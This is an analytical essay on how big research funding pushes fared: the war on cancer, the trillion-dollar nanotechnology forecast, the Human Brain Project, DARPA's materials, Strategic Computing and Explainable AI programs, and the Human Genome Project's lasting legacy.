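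The people who designed the act did not expect a quick cure. One of them, the financier Benno Schmidt, recalled in 1995 that nobody understood what cancer was, so basic research had to come first. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* contrasts this view with the public rhetoric, which turned many scientists against the plan. Philip Lee, chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, also warned in Time's *The Politics of Cancer* that a separate cancer agency would compete with the rest of medicine for money and talent. The final law instead expanded the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH. It gave the director wider powers and paid for fifteen more research centers, local cancer control programs and an international data bank, according to the President's Cancer Panel's *50th Anniversary National Cancer Act*.

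Criticism began before the anniversary. In 1975 the institute's director, Frank Rauscher, issued a report titled *Cancer Program is Well Underway*. The same year, an NBC reporter said the money had produced few tangible results, and the American Cancer Society had to answer charges of waste, as Retro Report's *The War on Cancer* shows. Three decades later, cancer still killed more than 500,000 Americans a year.

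Rauscher later said that identifying oncogenes, genes that can help turn a cell cancerous, was perhaps one of the program's most important legacies. His successor, Arthur Upton, named the growth in knowledge of the disease. Both statements appear in a collection by the Cancer History Project. Both men were judging a program they had run, but the achievements they named are close to what Schmidt said the country needed first and far from what the advertisements had promised.

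Congress did not cut the NIH's budget over the missed date. According to Smith's budget history, the NIH appropriation did not fall between 1970 and FY2006. High inflation in the 1970s could still have reduced what the money bought, and the NIH total doesn't show how the cancer institute's share changed.

Andrew von Eschenbach, the institute's director from 2002, later set a new target date of 2015 for eliminating suffering and death from cancer. In April 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked him how much money it would take to reach the goal by 2010. *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach* contains the institute's reply. Specter's request for an earlier date, when 2015 was already implausible, gave the institute little reason to back down. CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose* defended the goal but conceded that it might appear "impractical, if not irrational and impossible".

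By March 2006 von Eschenbach was writing that accomplishments mattered more than goals. Ten years later he told MedPage Today that his statement of the 2015 goal was the biggest mistake of his life, although he still thought the idea was right and blamed the way he had presented it (*Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure*, 2016). He had announced the goal as the doubling of the NIH budget was ending. Budgets then leveled off across the whole agency, so the slowdown in the cancer institute's funding is not evidence that Congress was punishing it.

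### A trillion dollars by 2015

The National Cancer Institute presented its nanotechnology plan as a way to help meet the 2015 goal. Nanotechnology already had a target for the same year. In 2000, a National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop estimated that the world would soon be making $1 trillion of nanotechnology products a year. Mihail Roco, the NSF engineer who had proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative to the White House, was the chief advocate of this figure. Roco (2001) wrote in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion of products in 10 to 15 years.

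Roco (2003), in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, said the estimate rested on an analysis of industrial research in the United States, Japan and Western Europe rather than on sales, since few such products existed. He divided the total by $500,000 of revenue per worker to get 2 million jobs. He added 2.5 related jobs for each of these, a ratio borrowed from information technology, for a total of 7 million. Others repeated the numbers carelessly, and the consulting firm Cientifica later cited a forecast of 200 million workers, 100 times the original 2 million.

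Much depends on what "affect" means. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains that market reports counted the full price of any product that contained nanotechnology. A $100 dose of a drug containing 10 cents of nanomaterial added $100 to the market total. Lux Research, one of the firms that produced such totals, expected 2010 sales of $3.6 billion for nanomaterials themselves, but about $1.5 trillion for all the products containing them.

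Computer chips had a similar effect. In *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, Roco (2023) estimates that chips with features smaller than 100 nanometers brought in about 60% of semiconductor revenue in 2010, but that only about 30% came from chips that also had the unusual behavior the initiative's definition requires. Chipmakers had been shrinking components for decades, so some of the trillion dollars would have come without the initiative.

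NSF announced that the world had reached the target in 2013, two years early. It relied on a Lux survey that found revenue from products using nanotechnology had grown from $339 billion in 2010 to more than $1 trillion. NSF and the initiative's coordinating office had helped pay for the survey, according to Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available*. The survey's 2010 figure was less than a quarter of what Lux had earlier forecast for that year. The Congressional Research Service noted that in 2014 Lux projected $4.4 trillion by 2018, but Roco's own estimate for 2020 is about $3 trillion.

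His jobs figures cannot confirm the forecast, because he still gets them by dividing revenue by $500,000. In a 2006 review of the initiative, the National Academies found that Lux's job counts for 2004 showed a slight increase in research jobs but none in manufacturing jobs, which suggested that companies had moved existing workers onto the new products.

A rival firm forecast that nanotechnology sales would reach only $26 billion in 2015. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* argues that the two forecasts need not conflict, because they measure different things. But a legislator who hears "trillion-dollar market" is unlikely to ask whether it includes the full price of a car that contains nanomaterials. By 2010 the trillion-dollar figure seemed to be "the standard justification for requesting funding", according to Nanowerk's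 *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010).

The initiative's budget did not follow the forecast, and it was below its FY2010 peak when NSF announced success. Roco puts total public investment by 2023 at about $40 billion.

### A simulated brain within ten years

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that scientists could simulate the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, on a supercomputer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. At the time his laboratory in Lausanne was simulating a small piece of a rat's brain. He suggested that the full model might be conscious, help researchers discover drugs and replace some animal experiments.

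The European Commission was then looking for large projects that would help European industry catch up with the United States in computing. It created a competition for "flagships" worth about €1 billion each over ten years. A secret jury of 25 experts, nearly all from outside neuroscience, chose two winners from six finalists. In January 2013 the Commission announced that the Human Brain Project was one of the winners. The plan relied on member states and other institutions for $570 million of its funding.

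In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter calling the Human Brain Project ill-conceived and threatening a boycott. More than 500 signed within days (Science|Business' *Brainstorm*, 2014), and the total later passed 800. They objected to the science, to opaque decisions and to a plan that removed cognitive neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces thought and behavior) from the core program. Markram replied that resistance was natural when an old paradigm gave way, and that biologists had reacted the same way to the Human Genome Project (Deccan Herald's *Brain mapping hurdles*). The Commission stood by the project but said it would examine the management (Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU*, 2014).

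Markram agreed to mediation. All but two of the 27 scientists on the committee sided with the critics on nearly every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that divided the money among 112 institutions, and that the board had funded its own members' projects. They also criticized the project for raising "unrealistic expectations", which had led to a "loss of scientific credibility".

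In February 2015 the board voted to disband its three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). Markram lost his place in the leadership. The project brought back cognitive neuroscience, required every group to reapply for money every two years, and put more effort into data tools and software with uses beyond simulation.

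The successor is EBRAINS, a research infrastructure that offers brain atlases, shared data, modeling software and computing resources. Its main grant, for a project with 59 partner institutions in 16 countries, is worth €38 million and runs until 2026 (EBRAINS). That is about €13 million a year over the three years from January 2024, compared with a planned €100 million a year for the original project. EBRAINS also receives fees from eleven national nodes, according to the EU project database CORDIS.

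EBRAINS has users, staff and partners, but it still depends on one project grant after another. An 18-month EU project is now preparing a permanent legal form and a financial plan for it. A call for proposals that closed in June 2026, listed in reflecta's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research*, offered another €32 million.

### What a missed promise costs

People often warn that overpromising destroys a field's credibility. That could mean funders cut its funding, its leaders lose their standing, or the public stops trusting scientists, and the evidence for each is different.

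| Promise | Money afterwards | Leaders | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cure by 1976 | No fall in the NIH appropriation until FY2006 | Rauscher directed the institute until 1976 | Critical television reports in 1975 |
| End of cancer suffering and death by 2015 | Level budgets across the NIH after FY2003 | Von Eschenbach expressed regret in 2016 | No measurement found |
| Trillion-dollar nanotechnology market by 2015 | Cut by a quarter after FY2010, then higher than before | Roco still at NSF in 2023 | Many people had never heard of the field |
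| Simulated brain within ten years | Much smaller successor grant | Markram lost his position | Open revolt by scientists; no measurement for the public |

The best-documented cost is a leader's loss of standing, and Markram's case is the clearest. But he lost his position about four years before his ten-year deadline, so missing it can't have been the reason. Neuroscientists had never believed the promise, and the conflicts of interest gave them a separate reason to revolt. The competition's other winner, a project to develop the material graphene, received the same sum and avoided controversy. Scientific American attributes this to looser, more inclusive management and to a practical engineering goal that did not depend on filling large gaps in basic knowledge. This suggests that an ambitious promise does the most damage when specialists think it is false and have no say in how the money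 is spent.

None of the four cases shows a funder cutting a budget because a target date had passed. This is limited evidence that missing a target does not reduce funding, because nobody knows what the budgets would have been if the advocates had been more careful. Congress might have given the cancer institute more in the late 1970s if its supporters had not promised a cure. All four programs also had universities and researchers that wanted the money to continue, and the NIH had patients' groups as well. A program without such allies might be easier to close.

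Loss of public trust is the least documented consequence of missed promises. Criticism on television shows that reporters noticed the gap between promise and result, but it doesn't show that viewers lost faith in cancer research. Some promises may never have reached the public, so missing them would not have disappointed people. Roco cited an early survey in which 32% of Americans and about 54% of Europeans answered "don't know" about nanotechnology. IEEE Spectrum's *Does Hype Surrounding Nanotechnology Even Matter* questions whether the exaggeration did any harm.

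A promise can also do harm long before its deadline by changing what gets funded. The Human Brain Project dropped cognitive neuroscience from its core while it pursued the simulation, and restored it only after a public revolt.

### Whether investment needs exaggeration

Some people defend big promises by arguing that a new field needs many people to invest at once. Suppose a company must spend $20 million to develop a microscope and earns $100,000 on each sale, so it needs 200 buyers to break even. Only 50 laboratories work in the field, and others won't enter it without the microscope. The company and the laboratories wait for each other. If a public forecast convinces both that the field is about to grow, the company builds the microscope, the laboratories buy it, and the forecast comes true partly because people believed it.

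Something like this may have happened in nanotechnology. In 2001 Roco wrote that awareness of the technology's potential had begun to move people and money into industry. He reported that large companies and several countries were concerned with "not losing the train this time", after missing earlier chances in biotechnology and computing. Government spending on nanotechnology worldwide rose from $825 million in 2000 to almost $3 billion in 2003. But Roco was the field's leading promoter, and some of the increase may have been relabeled research. Governments may also have been reacting to the size of the American budget rather than the market forecast.

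In the microscope example, people have to believe the forecast, but it doesn't have to be exaggerated. The company needs to expect only 200 buyers to build a factory, and a forecast of 10,000 might lead it to build one that is far too large. An advocate could answer that listeners discount whatever they hear. If the company halves every forecast, it will treat an honest estimate of 300 buyers as 150 and won't build. Advocates who expect this will therefore inflate their numbers, and the more they inflate them, the more listeners will discount later forecasts, including honest ones.

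## What DARPA programs left behind when they ended

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, plans for its programs to end. It pays for a few years of work toward a stated technical goal, and anyone who wants to continue the research after that has to find money elsewhere.

### A manager, a goal and a deadline

The government created the agency in 1958, after Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. It runs no laboratories. Its program managers are scientists and engineers who rotate in from universities and companies. A manager asks researchers what might be possible, persuades the director to back a program, and funds several teams, often with competing approaches to the same problem.

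DARPA teams have to meet milestones. In the 1970s the director George Heilmeier began asking what each proposal's "mid-term exams" would be. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, tied funding to go/no-go reviews, in which a team had to show a result agreed in advance, usually within six to nine months. One program from his time aimed to use light to carry signals inside computer chips. Teams had nine months to build the devices, then two years to connect them into networks, with a milestone every six months. In DARPA programs, a third and final phase usually covers the handover to the military or industry. DARPA can drop a team that fails a review, so even a four-year program may support a given laboratory for less than a year.

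For *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs (2010) interviewed more than fifty people involved in four chip technologies that DARPA supported between 1992 and 2008. She found that managers did much of their work by connecting researchers who had no ties to one another. In the 1990s, one manager became interested in adding germanium to silicon, which changes how the material conducts electricity. He had heard about it from Eugene Fitzgerald, the founder of Amberwave, and Jason Woo at UCLA. Woo showed him a chart with two data points. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager told him, so Woo faxed a third the next day and received a small sum. The manager then called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that IBM was studying the same effect, and gave him about $2 million.

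Fitzgerald and Meyerson never published or patented anything together, but each learned what the other was doing because DARPA required the people it funded to present their research to each other at workshops. Leading scientists tend to guard early results, and Fuchs argues that the workshops spread knowledge that would otherwise have stayed inside one institution.

DARPA's choice of a topic also encourages other funders. A professor told Fuchs that after a DARPA grant and a paper or two, it becomes much easier to win an NSF grant, and that NSF money "usually comes in a second wave". Managers insisted that DARPA was not the "sustaining piece". In the germanium case, they thought the turning point came when IBM began investing its own money.

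A field without a second funder is vulnerable to cuts even while DARPA keeps funding it. After 2001, the agency's total budget held steady, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half, and academic computer scientists protested loudly.

### The materials laboratories

In the late 1950s, a federal committee concluded that materials research was short of trained people, laboratory space and equipment. Research executives at Bell Labs and General Electric were also pressing the Defense Department to support the field. The committee proposed building interdisciplinary laboratories on university campuses. In 1960 DARPA, then called ARPA, signed four-year renewable contracts with Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania, and nine more universities followed, according to the agency's *Materials Science*.

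The contracts provided block funding, a single sum for a whole laboratory instead of separate sums for each project. The National Academies noted that block funding with some assurance of continuity was new in the early 1960s. Block funding resembles the institutional grants that Lauer now proposes for the NIH. If an electron microscope costs $400,000 and a typical project has $100,000 a year, no professor can buy the microscope alone, but a laboratory that pools the money of twenty projects can, and the microscope stays when any one project ends.

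The University of Illinois set up its laboratory in 1962. Six existing departments ran it together, including physics, chemistry, ceramic engineering and one that included metallurgy, so its professors already belonged to departments. Construction of its building began in 1963, funded partly by ARPA and the Atomic Energy Commission. The NSF, a federal energy agency and the State of Illinois supported the laboratory later, according to the archival database SNAC.

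In 1972 the NSF took over the ARPA program and renamed it the Materials Research Laboratories. The National Research Council's *The National Science Foundation's Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers Program* (2007), a review of the NSF's later version of the program, describes the original's formula as patient support and major shared instruments.

The laboratories also helped turn materials science into a university discipline. Defense Media Network, a defense publisher, credits them with serving as a model for materials programs across the country. *From Materials Science to Nanotechnology* (Choi, 2013) describes how the materials center at Cornell brought together a new community of engineering professors, who went on to found other interdisciplinary centers. In 1977 they founded a national facility for making very small structures, more than two decades before the nanotechnology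 initiative began funding such facilities under its own label.

*Data on US Materials Research Laboratories* is more critical. Universities resisted interdisciplinary work, which brought professors less prestige and less clear rewards than work in their own disciplines. Industrial leaders rated most of the laboratories as very modest at interdisciplinary research and at working with companies. When the NSF took over, it dropped "interdisciplinary" from the name. The laboratories may have lasted partly because they adapted to the university's habits. If so, the program met its goal of training people and equipping campuses better than its goal of changing how professors work.

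Some of the new discipline already existed. Illinois had ceramics and metallurgy departments before it had a materials laboratory. A university could rename such a department without changing much of its research, so the buildings and instruments are better evidence of change than the name.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing program tried to produce machine intelligence by funding everything it might need at once. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent more than $1 billion on chip design, faster processors, new computer architectures and AI software, according to the defense website War on the Rocks. Three military applications were supposed to show what the research could do, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Army would get robotic vehicles, the Navy would get software to help commanders manage a battle, and Air Force pilots would get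 an intelligent assistant in the cockpit.

Roland and Shiman (2002) begin *Strategic Computing*, their history of the program, with Robert Kahn, the DARPA official who conceived it. They write that he saw it as a source of patronage for "his professional family" and then developed a rationale that would work politically. The program's applications fit that description, since each gave one of the armed services a reason to want the program and perhaps to pay for the technology later.

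The combined plan was more vulnerable to delays than a set of separate projects would have been. An intelligent copilot needs fast chips, a suitable computer and capable software, so a delay in any one holds up the whole system. If each has a 70% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, there is only about a one-in-three chance that all three will be. The chips and computers could still be useful to others, but AI software that fell short of its goal had fewer other customers.

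DARPA shifted its emphasis during the program. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history with no clear author, describes a skeptical internal review in 1987 and a reallocation from machine intelligence toward high-performance computing. It is a weak source, but it reports that funding for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, which suggests that DARPA did not simply cut AI. If those figures are right, even the higher amount was only about a twentieth of the program's average yearly spending.

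War on the Rocks describes the program's "eventual collapse". *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, judges the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. If so, better management or more money in the 1980s might not have been enough to achieve them.

Hardware research also had industry support. Fourteen American chip companies formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, in 1987, and the next year the federal government agreed to match their money with $100 million a year for five years, channeled through DARPA. SEMATECH was separate from Strategic Computing, but it meant that chip research in the same period could draw on companies that needed the results. AI research had much less of this support. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the growth of the AI research community had depended largely on public money, and that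 most of the federal share came from DARPA.

The AI research community survived the end of Strategic Computing, but this is a poor test of whether a field can outlive its funder, because DARPA never left AI. It later funded an AI program that produced the technologies behind Apple's Siri, according to the biography of the program's manager, David Gunning. Gunning also created DARPA's Explainable AI program.

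### Explainable AI

Many AI systems give answers without reasons that people can follow. DARPA formulated the Explainable AI program in 2015 to help people understand such systems and know when to trust them. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who receive a system's recommendations, and operators who send autonomous machines on missions. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions such a user might ask, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

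Research began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. The schedule allowed 18 months for demonstrations and 30 months for comparisons. Some teams built models that were easier to follow from the start, some modified neural networks to produce explanations, and others probed a finished system from outside to find a simpler approximation of it.

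Some results did not fit the program's assumption that the most accurate systems would be the hardest to explain. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who took over from Gunning as program manager in 2019, describes a Berkeley technique that checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence it learned from in training. The check raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small and come from a task in which the classes look very similar.

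About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Turek reports that participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of reading an explanation could also make people do worse. In experiments on self-driving cars, letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

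In one study, radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had learned something about the algorithm, which was the aim, but this doesn't show that they would diagnose patients better. About 85% of participants across the studies worked unsupervised, some of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so most of the findings may not carry over to trained analysts under pressure. Turek's list also has no effect sizes.

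In a 2021 retrospective, the program's managers and evaluators acknowledged that building a computational model of explanation, the psychology team's task, had proved "a bridge too far". The team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but let them work on a wider range, which gave a broader view of where explanations help but made the methods harder to compare. The managers and evaluators credited the program with stimulating research inside and outside its teams, and said that the field still needed good measures of whether an explanation works. They suggested that explainable AI might someday become a discipline, so even the program's sponsors did not think they had created one. The program left behind XAITK, a toolkit of software, papers and lessons for others to use.

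Research on explainable AI kept growing. *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) analyzed more than 16,000 papers for the French data protection authority. Terms such as "explainable AI" spread suddenly from 2016 and gradually replaced "interpretability". The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) links its popularity to DARPA. The program's teams did not start until 2017, so their results cannot explain the initial growth. The program's announcement may have contributed, along with the success of deep learning, and some of the growth probably came from researchers using a new name for existing work. European data protection law soon gave researchers another reason to work on explanations, which remained after the program ended.

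The field is large but unsettled. Berkouk and colleagues found that nearly 60% of its 100 most-cited authors had published nothing on deep learning before entering the field. They also found that survey articles were at least five times as common as in comparable topics, and they read this as a sign that researchers have not agreed on the foundations. Srinivas similarly complains in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that thousands of papers have produced no single definition or standard test.

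### How much interpretability research descends from it

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, is now a prominent part of the field, but its origins are mostly separate from the DARPA program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces it to Chris Olah, who coined the term, and to a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. Several of those researchers later moved to Anthropic, where the work shifted from images to language. Olah chose the term to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Several DARPA teams had worked on saliency maps, so the new term partly separated his work from the kind of research the program supported.

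Another community had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016 and held its first workshop on the subject in 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its members complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods, then began calling their own work "mechanistic" because the word attracted students and funders. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention millions of dollars in philanthropic grants but do not describe DARPA as playing any role.

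DARPA's Explainable AI program had some influence on today's research on model internals, though probably a minor one. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which matches individual units in a vision network to concepts people recognize, acknowledges a grant from the program. David Bau, one of the paper's authors, later helped organize a series of workshops on mechanistic interpretability in New England. The paper first appeared in the year the program's research began, so DARPA was probably supporting work already under way.

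### What outlasted the money

| Program | Main things the money paid for | Support afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials laboratories, 1960–1972 | Campus laboratories, shared instruments, training | NSF took over the whole program | A university discipline and its facilities |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Chips, computers, AI software, military applications | DARPA, with changed priorities; industry for chips | A research community still dependent on DARPA |
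| Explainable AI, 2017–2021 | Twelve teams and their user studies | Many funders, with demand from regulation | A popular name, a toolkit and a large, unsettled literature |

Money and time alone don't explain the differences. Strategic Computing lasted almost as long as ARPA's materials program and spent over $1 billion, but it left no comparable institution. The materials laboratories had a funder ready to take over all of them at once, so no university had to find its own replacement. They also left behind instruments that professors needed regardless of the program.

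A permanent post protects a researcher's job when a grant ends, but it doesn't ensure that the researcher stays in the field. A professor of medicine who joins an explainable AI team, for example, can go back to medicine. At Cornell, the professors around the materials center formed a community that built further centers, which gave them a reason to stay with the subject. The three cases are not enough to determine which factor mattered most, because the materials laboratories had all of them, along with companies eager to hire their graduates.

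The record of DARPA's work also favors its successes. The agency keeps a timeline of its innovations, which includes the materials laboratories. Fuchs studied four technologies that were important, or expected to become important, to the chip industry, and two had already reached commercial products. She left it to future research to ask how managers handle technologies that nobody adopts. She could not obtain any summaries of DARPA's summer science conferences from Tether's years, when the agency classified more of its research, though the summaries may not have been released yet.

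When a program fails, its manager moves on and its teams write proposals on other subjects, so few people have a reason to write its history. Suppose 20 of 100 programs succeed, and historians describe all 20 but only ten of the failures. A reader will find 30 cases, two-thirds of them successes, and could easily conclude that DARPA's model usually works, when it works one time in five.

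## How the Human Genome Project left a lasting field

The Human Genome Project, like a DARPA program, had a technical goal and an end date. It met its goal in 2003 and closed, but more than twenty years later genomics, the study of whole genomes, still has its own NIH institute and training programs.

DNA carries information in the order of four chemical units called bases, and sequencing means reading that order. A human genome contains about 3 billion pairs of bases. The project's main product was a reference sequence, a standard that scientists can compare with anyone's DNA.

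### A surge with a countable product

The Department of Energy (DOE) started the project because it had a long-standing duty to study how radiation damages genes. In 1986 it became the first federal agency to fund a genome program, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The joint project with the NIH formally began in October 1990. Planners expected the project to cost about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion.

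Federal spending rose almost fivefold in three years, from $27.9 million in FY1988 to $134.8 million in FY1991. It then grew by about 10% a year and reached $437 million in FY2003. The yearly figures add up to $3.8 billion, nearly three-quarters of it from the NIH. Inflation explains much of the gap between that sum and the planned $3 billion, since most of the spending came late and prices rose by about 40% between 1990 and 2003.

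The two agencies worked to five-year plans and revised them as the technology improved. Managers could judge progress by counting bases, a much firmer test than Congress had for the war on cancer. The international project took four years to produce its first billion base pairs and less than four months to produce the second. It announced a rough draft in 2000 and finished two years ahead of schedule.

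Sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the project's budget, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Budget*. The rest paid for research on diseases and on organisms such as yeast, worms and mice, and for new laboratory technology, computing and ethical studies. Most of the money therefore went to research and tools that biologists could use even if the human sequence was late.

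### The letters of 1990

In February 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to the NIH's acting director that the project was "mediocre science and terrible science policy". He circulated the letter, and a total of 55 people from 33 institutions wrote to the NIH in opposition, according to Utz in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, an online exhibit by the NIH's genome institute.

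Rechsteiner (1990) argued that about 95% of human DNA does not code for proteins and might be "junk". Scientists had found the genes responsible for cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy with rough maps of the genome, and he thought better maps would help more than a complete sequence. He also objected to the project's cost of $200 million a year, which could support 1,000 R01 grants. He expected the money to go instead to about ten sequencing centers that would employ "armies of technicians", while the grants would train students and postdocs.

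Some scientists who opposed the project had results that supported a narrower approach. The geneticist Lewis Kunkel, whose laboratory had cloned the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Mapping the Human Genome* that the project was taking money from research on diseases.

The table compares the NIH's genome spending with the agency's total budget in the six years when the project spent the most, as a check on the claim about cost. The genome spending figures come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

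| Fiscal year | NIH spending on the project | NIH budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $218 million | $13.7 billion | 1.6% |
| 1999 | $226 million | $15.6 billion | 1.4% |
| 2000 | $272 million | $17.8 billion | 1.5% |
| 2001 | $308 million | $20.5 billion | 1.5% |
| 2002 | $347 million | $23.5 billion | 1.5% |
| 2003 | $373 million | $27.1 billion | 1.4% |

Rechsteiner was right about the number of grants. The NIH's part of the project first passed $200 million in 1998, when a new R01 cost about $217,000 a year, so the money would have supported roughly 1,000 of them at once. But if each lasted four years, the NIH would have started only about 250 more each year. That would have raised the 1998 success rate from 31.1% to 32.2%.

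Even that may overstate the loss. The calculation assumes that Congress would have given the NIH the same total without the project, and that none of the genome money went out as ordinary grants, although some did. The loss might have looked larger to an applicant in 1990, when the planned $200 million a year would have taken a larger share of a much smaller NIH budget, but the NIH spent only $59.5 million on the project that year.

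Rechsteiner had also feared that after 15 years the project's leaders would announce that they were "only half-finished". Janet Stavnezer, another of the letter writers, had called most of the genome junk, but she recently told the institute that the project had been important and wonderful. The institute exists because of the project, so its choice of whom to quote is not neutral.

### Cheaper sequencing

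A sequencing machine of the 1990s could read only several hundred bases at a time, so laboratories cut the DNA into pieces, copied them in bacteria, read many short fragments and used the overlaps to put the fragments in order. Public money improved each of these steps. DOE grants supported the development of artificial chromosomes that let bacteria copy long stretches of human DNA, and of fluorescent dyes that replaced radioactive labels and made automated reading possible. The agency also paid for early work on a machine developed by Richard Mathies at Berkeley and for research by Norman Dovichi at the University of Alberta that contributed to its main rival, the Perkin-Elmer 3700. Oak Ridge, a DOE laboratory, naturally stresses the DOE's part but acknowledges that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made equally important investments.

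By 2011 the cost of sequencing had fallen about 15,000-fold, according to a supporter of the project quoted in The Scientist's *Billion dollar babies of the human genome*. The reference sequence also reduced costs, because a scientist studying a new patient can match short fragments against it, which is much easier than assembling a whole genome from scratch. These changes made it cheaper and easier for biologists to adopt genomic methods, and they lasted after the project's grants ended.

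### Daily release of data

Biologists usually released data when they published a paper. In 1992 the NIH and DOE began requiring the project's scientists to deposit maps and sequences in public databases within six months. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders shortened the limit to a day. The rule, known as the Bermuda Principles, covered human DNA at first and was extended to the other organisms in 1998.

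*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to biologists who studied a nematode worm. Two leaders of that research, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had found that early sharing helped scattered laboratories check one another's data and divide up the work. For example, if one center strayed into a neighboring stretch of chromosome that a second center was reading, daily release would let the second center notice the overlap the next morning and move on. Under the six-month rule, it might spend months reading the same DNA.

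The rule also served to keep companies and universities from patenting genes in ways that would obstruct research, and to stop the large centers from gaining an advantage through early access to their own data. Some scientists worried that hasty release would spread errors or cost them publications. From 1998 to 2003 the project repeatedly revised its guidance on how outsiders could use the data while giving its producers a fair chance to publish their own analysis.

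Countries agreed to the rule because of money as well as principle. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, so other countries had to accept the rule if they wanted to take part. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to policies that conflicted with it. A funder with a small share of a field's budget would find it much harder to impose such a rule.

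Releasing the sequence data daily helped genomics outlast the project because scientists could use it without a sequencing machine or a place in the consortium. Later genomics projects adopted similar policies, and the NIH required rapid sharing in many of its grants.

### An institute with more work to do

The NIH ran its part of the project through a new center, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The institute had its own budget, staff and advisory council, and its purpose was broader than the reference sequence. It supports research that applies to many diseases, while the NIH sends disease-specific proposals to other institutes, according to NIH's *Inside Extramural* (2026). So when the sequence was finished, the project's scientists did not have to persuade a new agency to adopt their field, unlike the materials laboratories, which had needed the NSF to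 take them over when DARPA withdrew.

The sequence also created more work. A single reference does not show how people differ, so the International HapMap Project looked for patterns of common DNA variants in 270 people from Nigeria, Japan, China and families in a French collection. Some of the centers that had sequenced the genome took part, which let them keep using their equipment and experienced staff. NHGRI's *109th Meeting of the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2026) shows that the council was still considering renewals in September 2026, including a second phase of a program that switches off genes in cells to learn what they do.

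The project also did better at attracting people than its critics had expected. Mary Sue Coleman, a biochemist who wrote to the NIH in 1990, thought the repetitive work would not help young scientists' careers. But the project needed people to write software and analyze large amounts of data as well as run machines, and it drew in engineers, mathematicians and statisticians. *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026) reports that more than 350 people attended the institute's annual training meeting in March 2026. This is good evidence that the institute still trains people, although some of them would have become biologists anyway.

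The ethics program has lasted too. In 1988, at the press conference announcing his appointment to lead the NIH's genome effort, James Watson unexpectedly said that the effort should pay for research on ethical and social implications. The NIH and DOE set aside 3% to 5% of their genome budgets for this, which would come to between $110 million and $190 million over the whole project. According to *Adapt or perish?*, the NIH quickly became the world's largest public funder of bioethics.

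Critics doubted the program's independence because the project it was supposed to examine funded its researchers. Watson reportedly said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", and some observers saw the program as a concession he made to win political support for the science. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* describes both these complaints and the program's effects. A fixed share of the budget gave ethicists jobs and grants for decades, but no power over the project.

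### A few large centers

Large centers could sequence DNA far more cheaply than ordinary laboratories. Suppose the robots, software and engineers for a sequencing line cost $5 million a year, and chemicals cost another five cents a base. A laboratory that reads 10 million bases a year pays 55 cents a base, while a center that reads 500 million pays six cents. Reading 3 billion bases would cost $1.65 billion at the laboratory's price and $180 million at the center's.

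As the work grew, most of the human sequencing moved to five large centers, four in the United States and one in Britain. This is consistent with Utz's statement that individual laboratories did most of the sequencing with R01 and P01 grants, because a P01 pays for several related projects under one leader, and a laboratory with one can be very large. Money for technology and analysis reached more people, and the DOE program alone supported about 200 principal investigators at a time.

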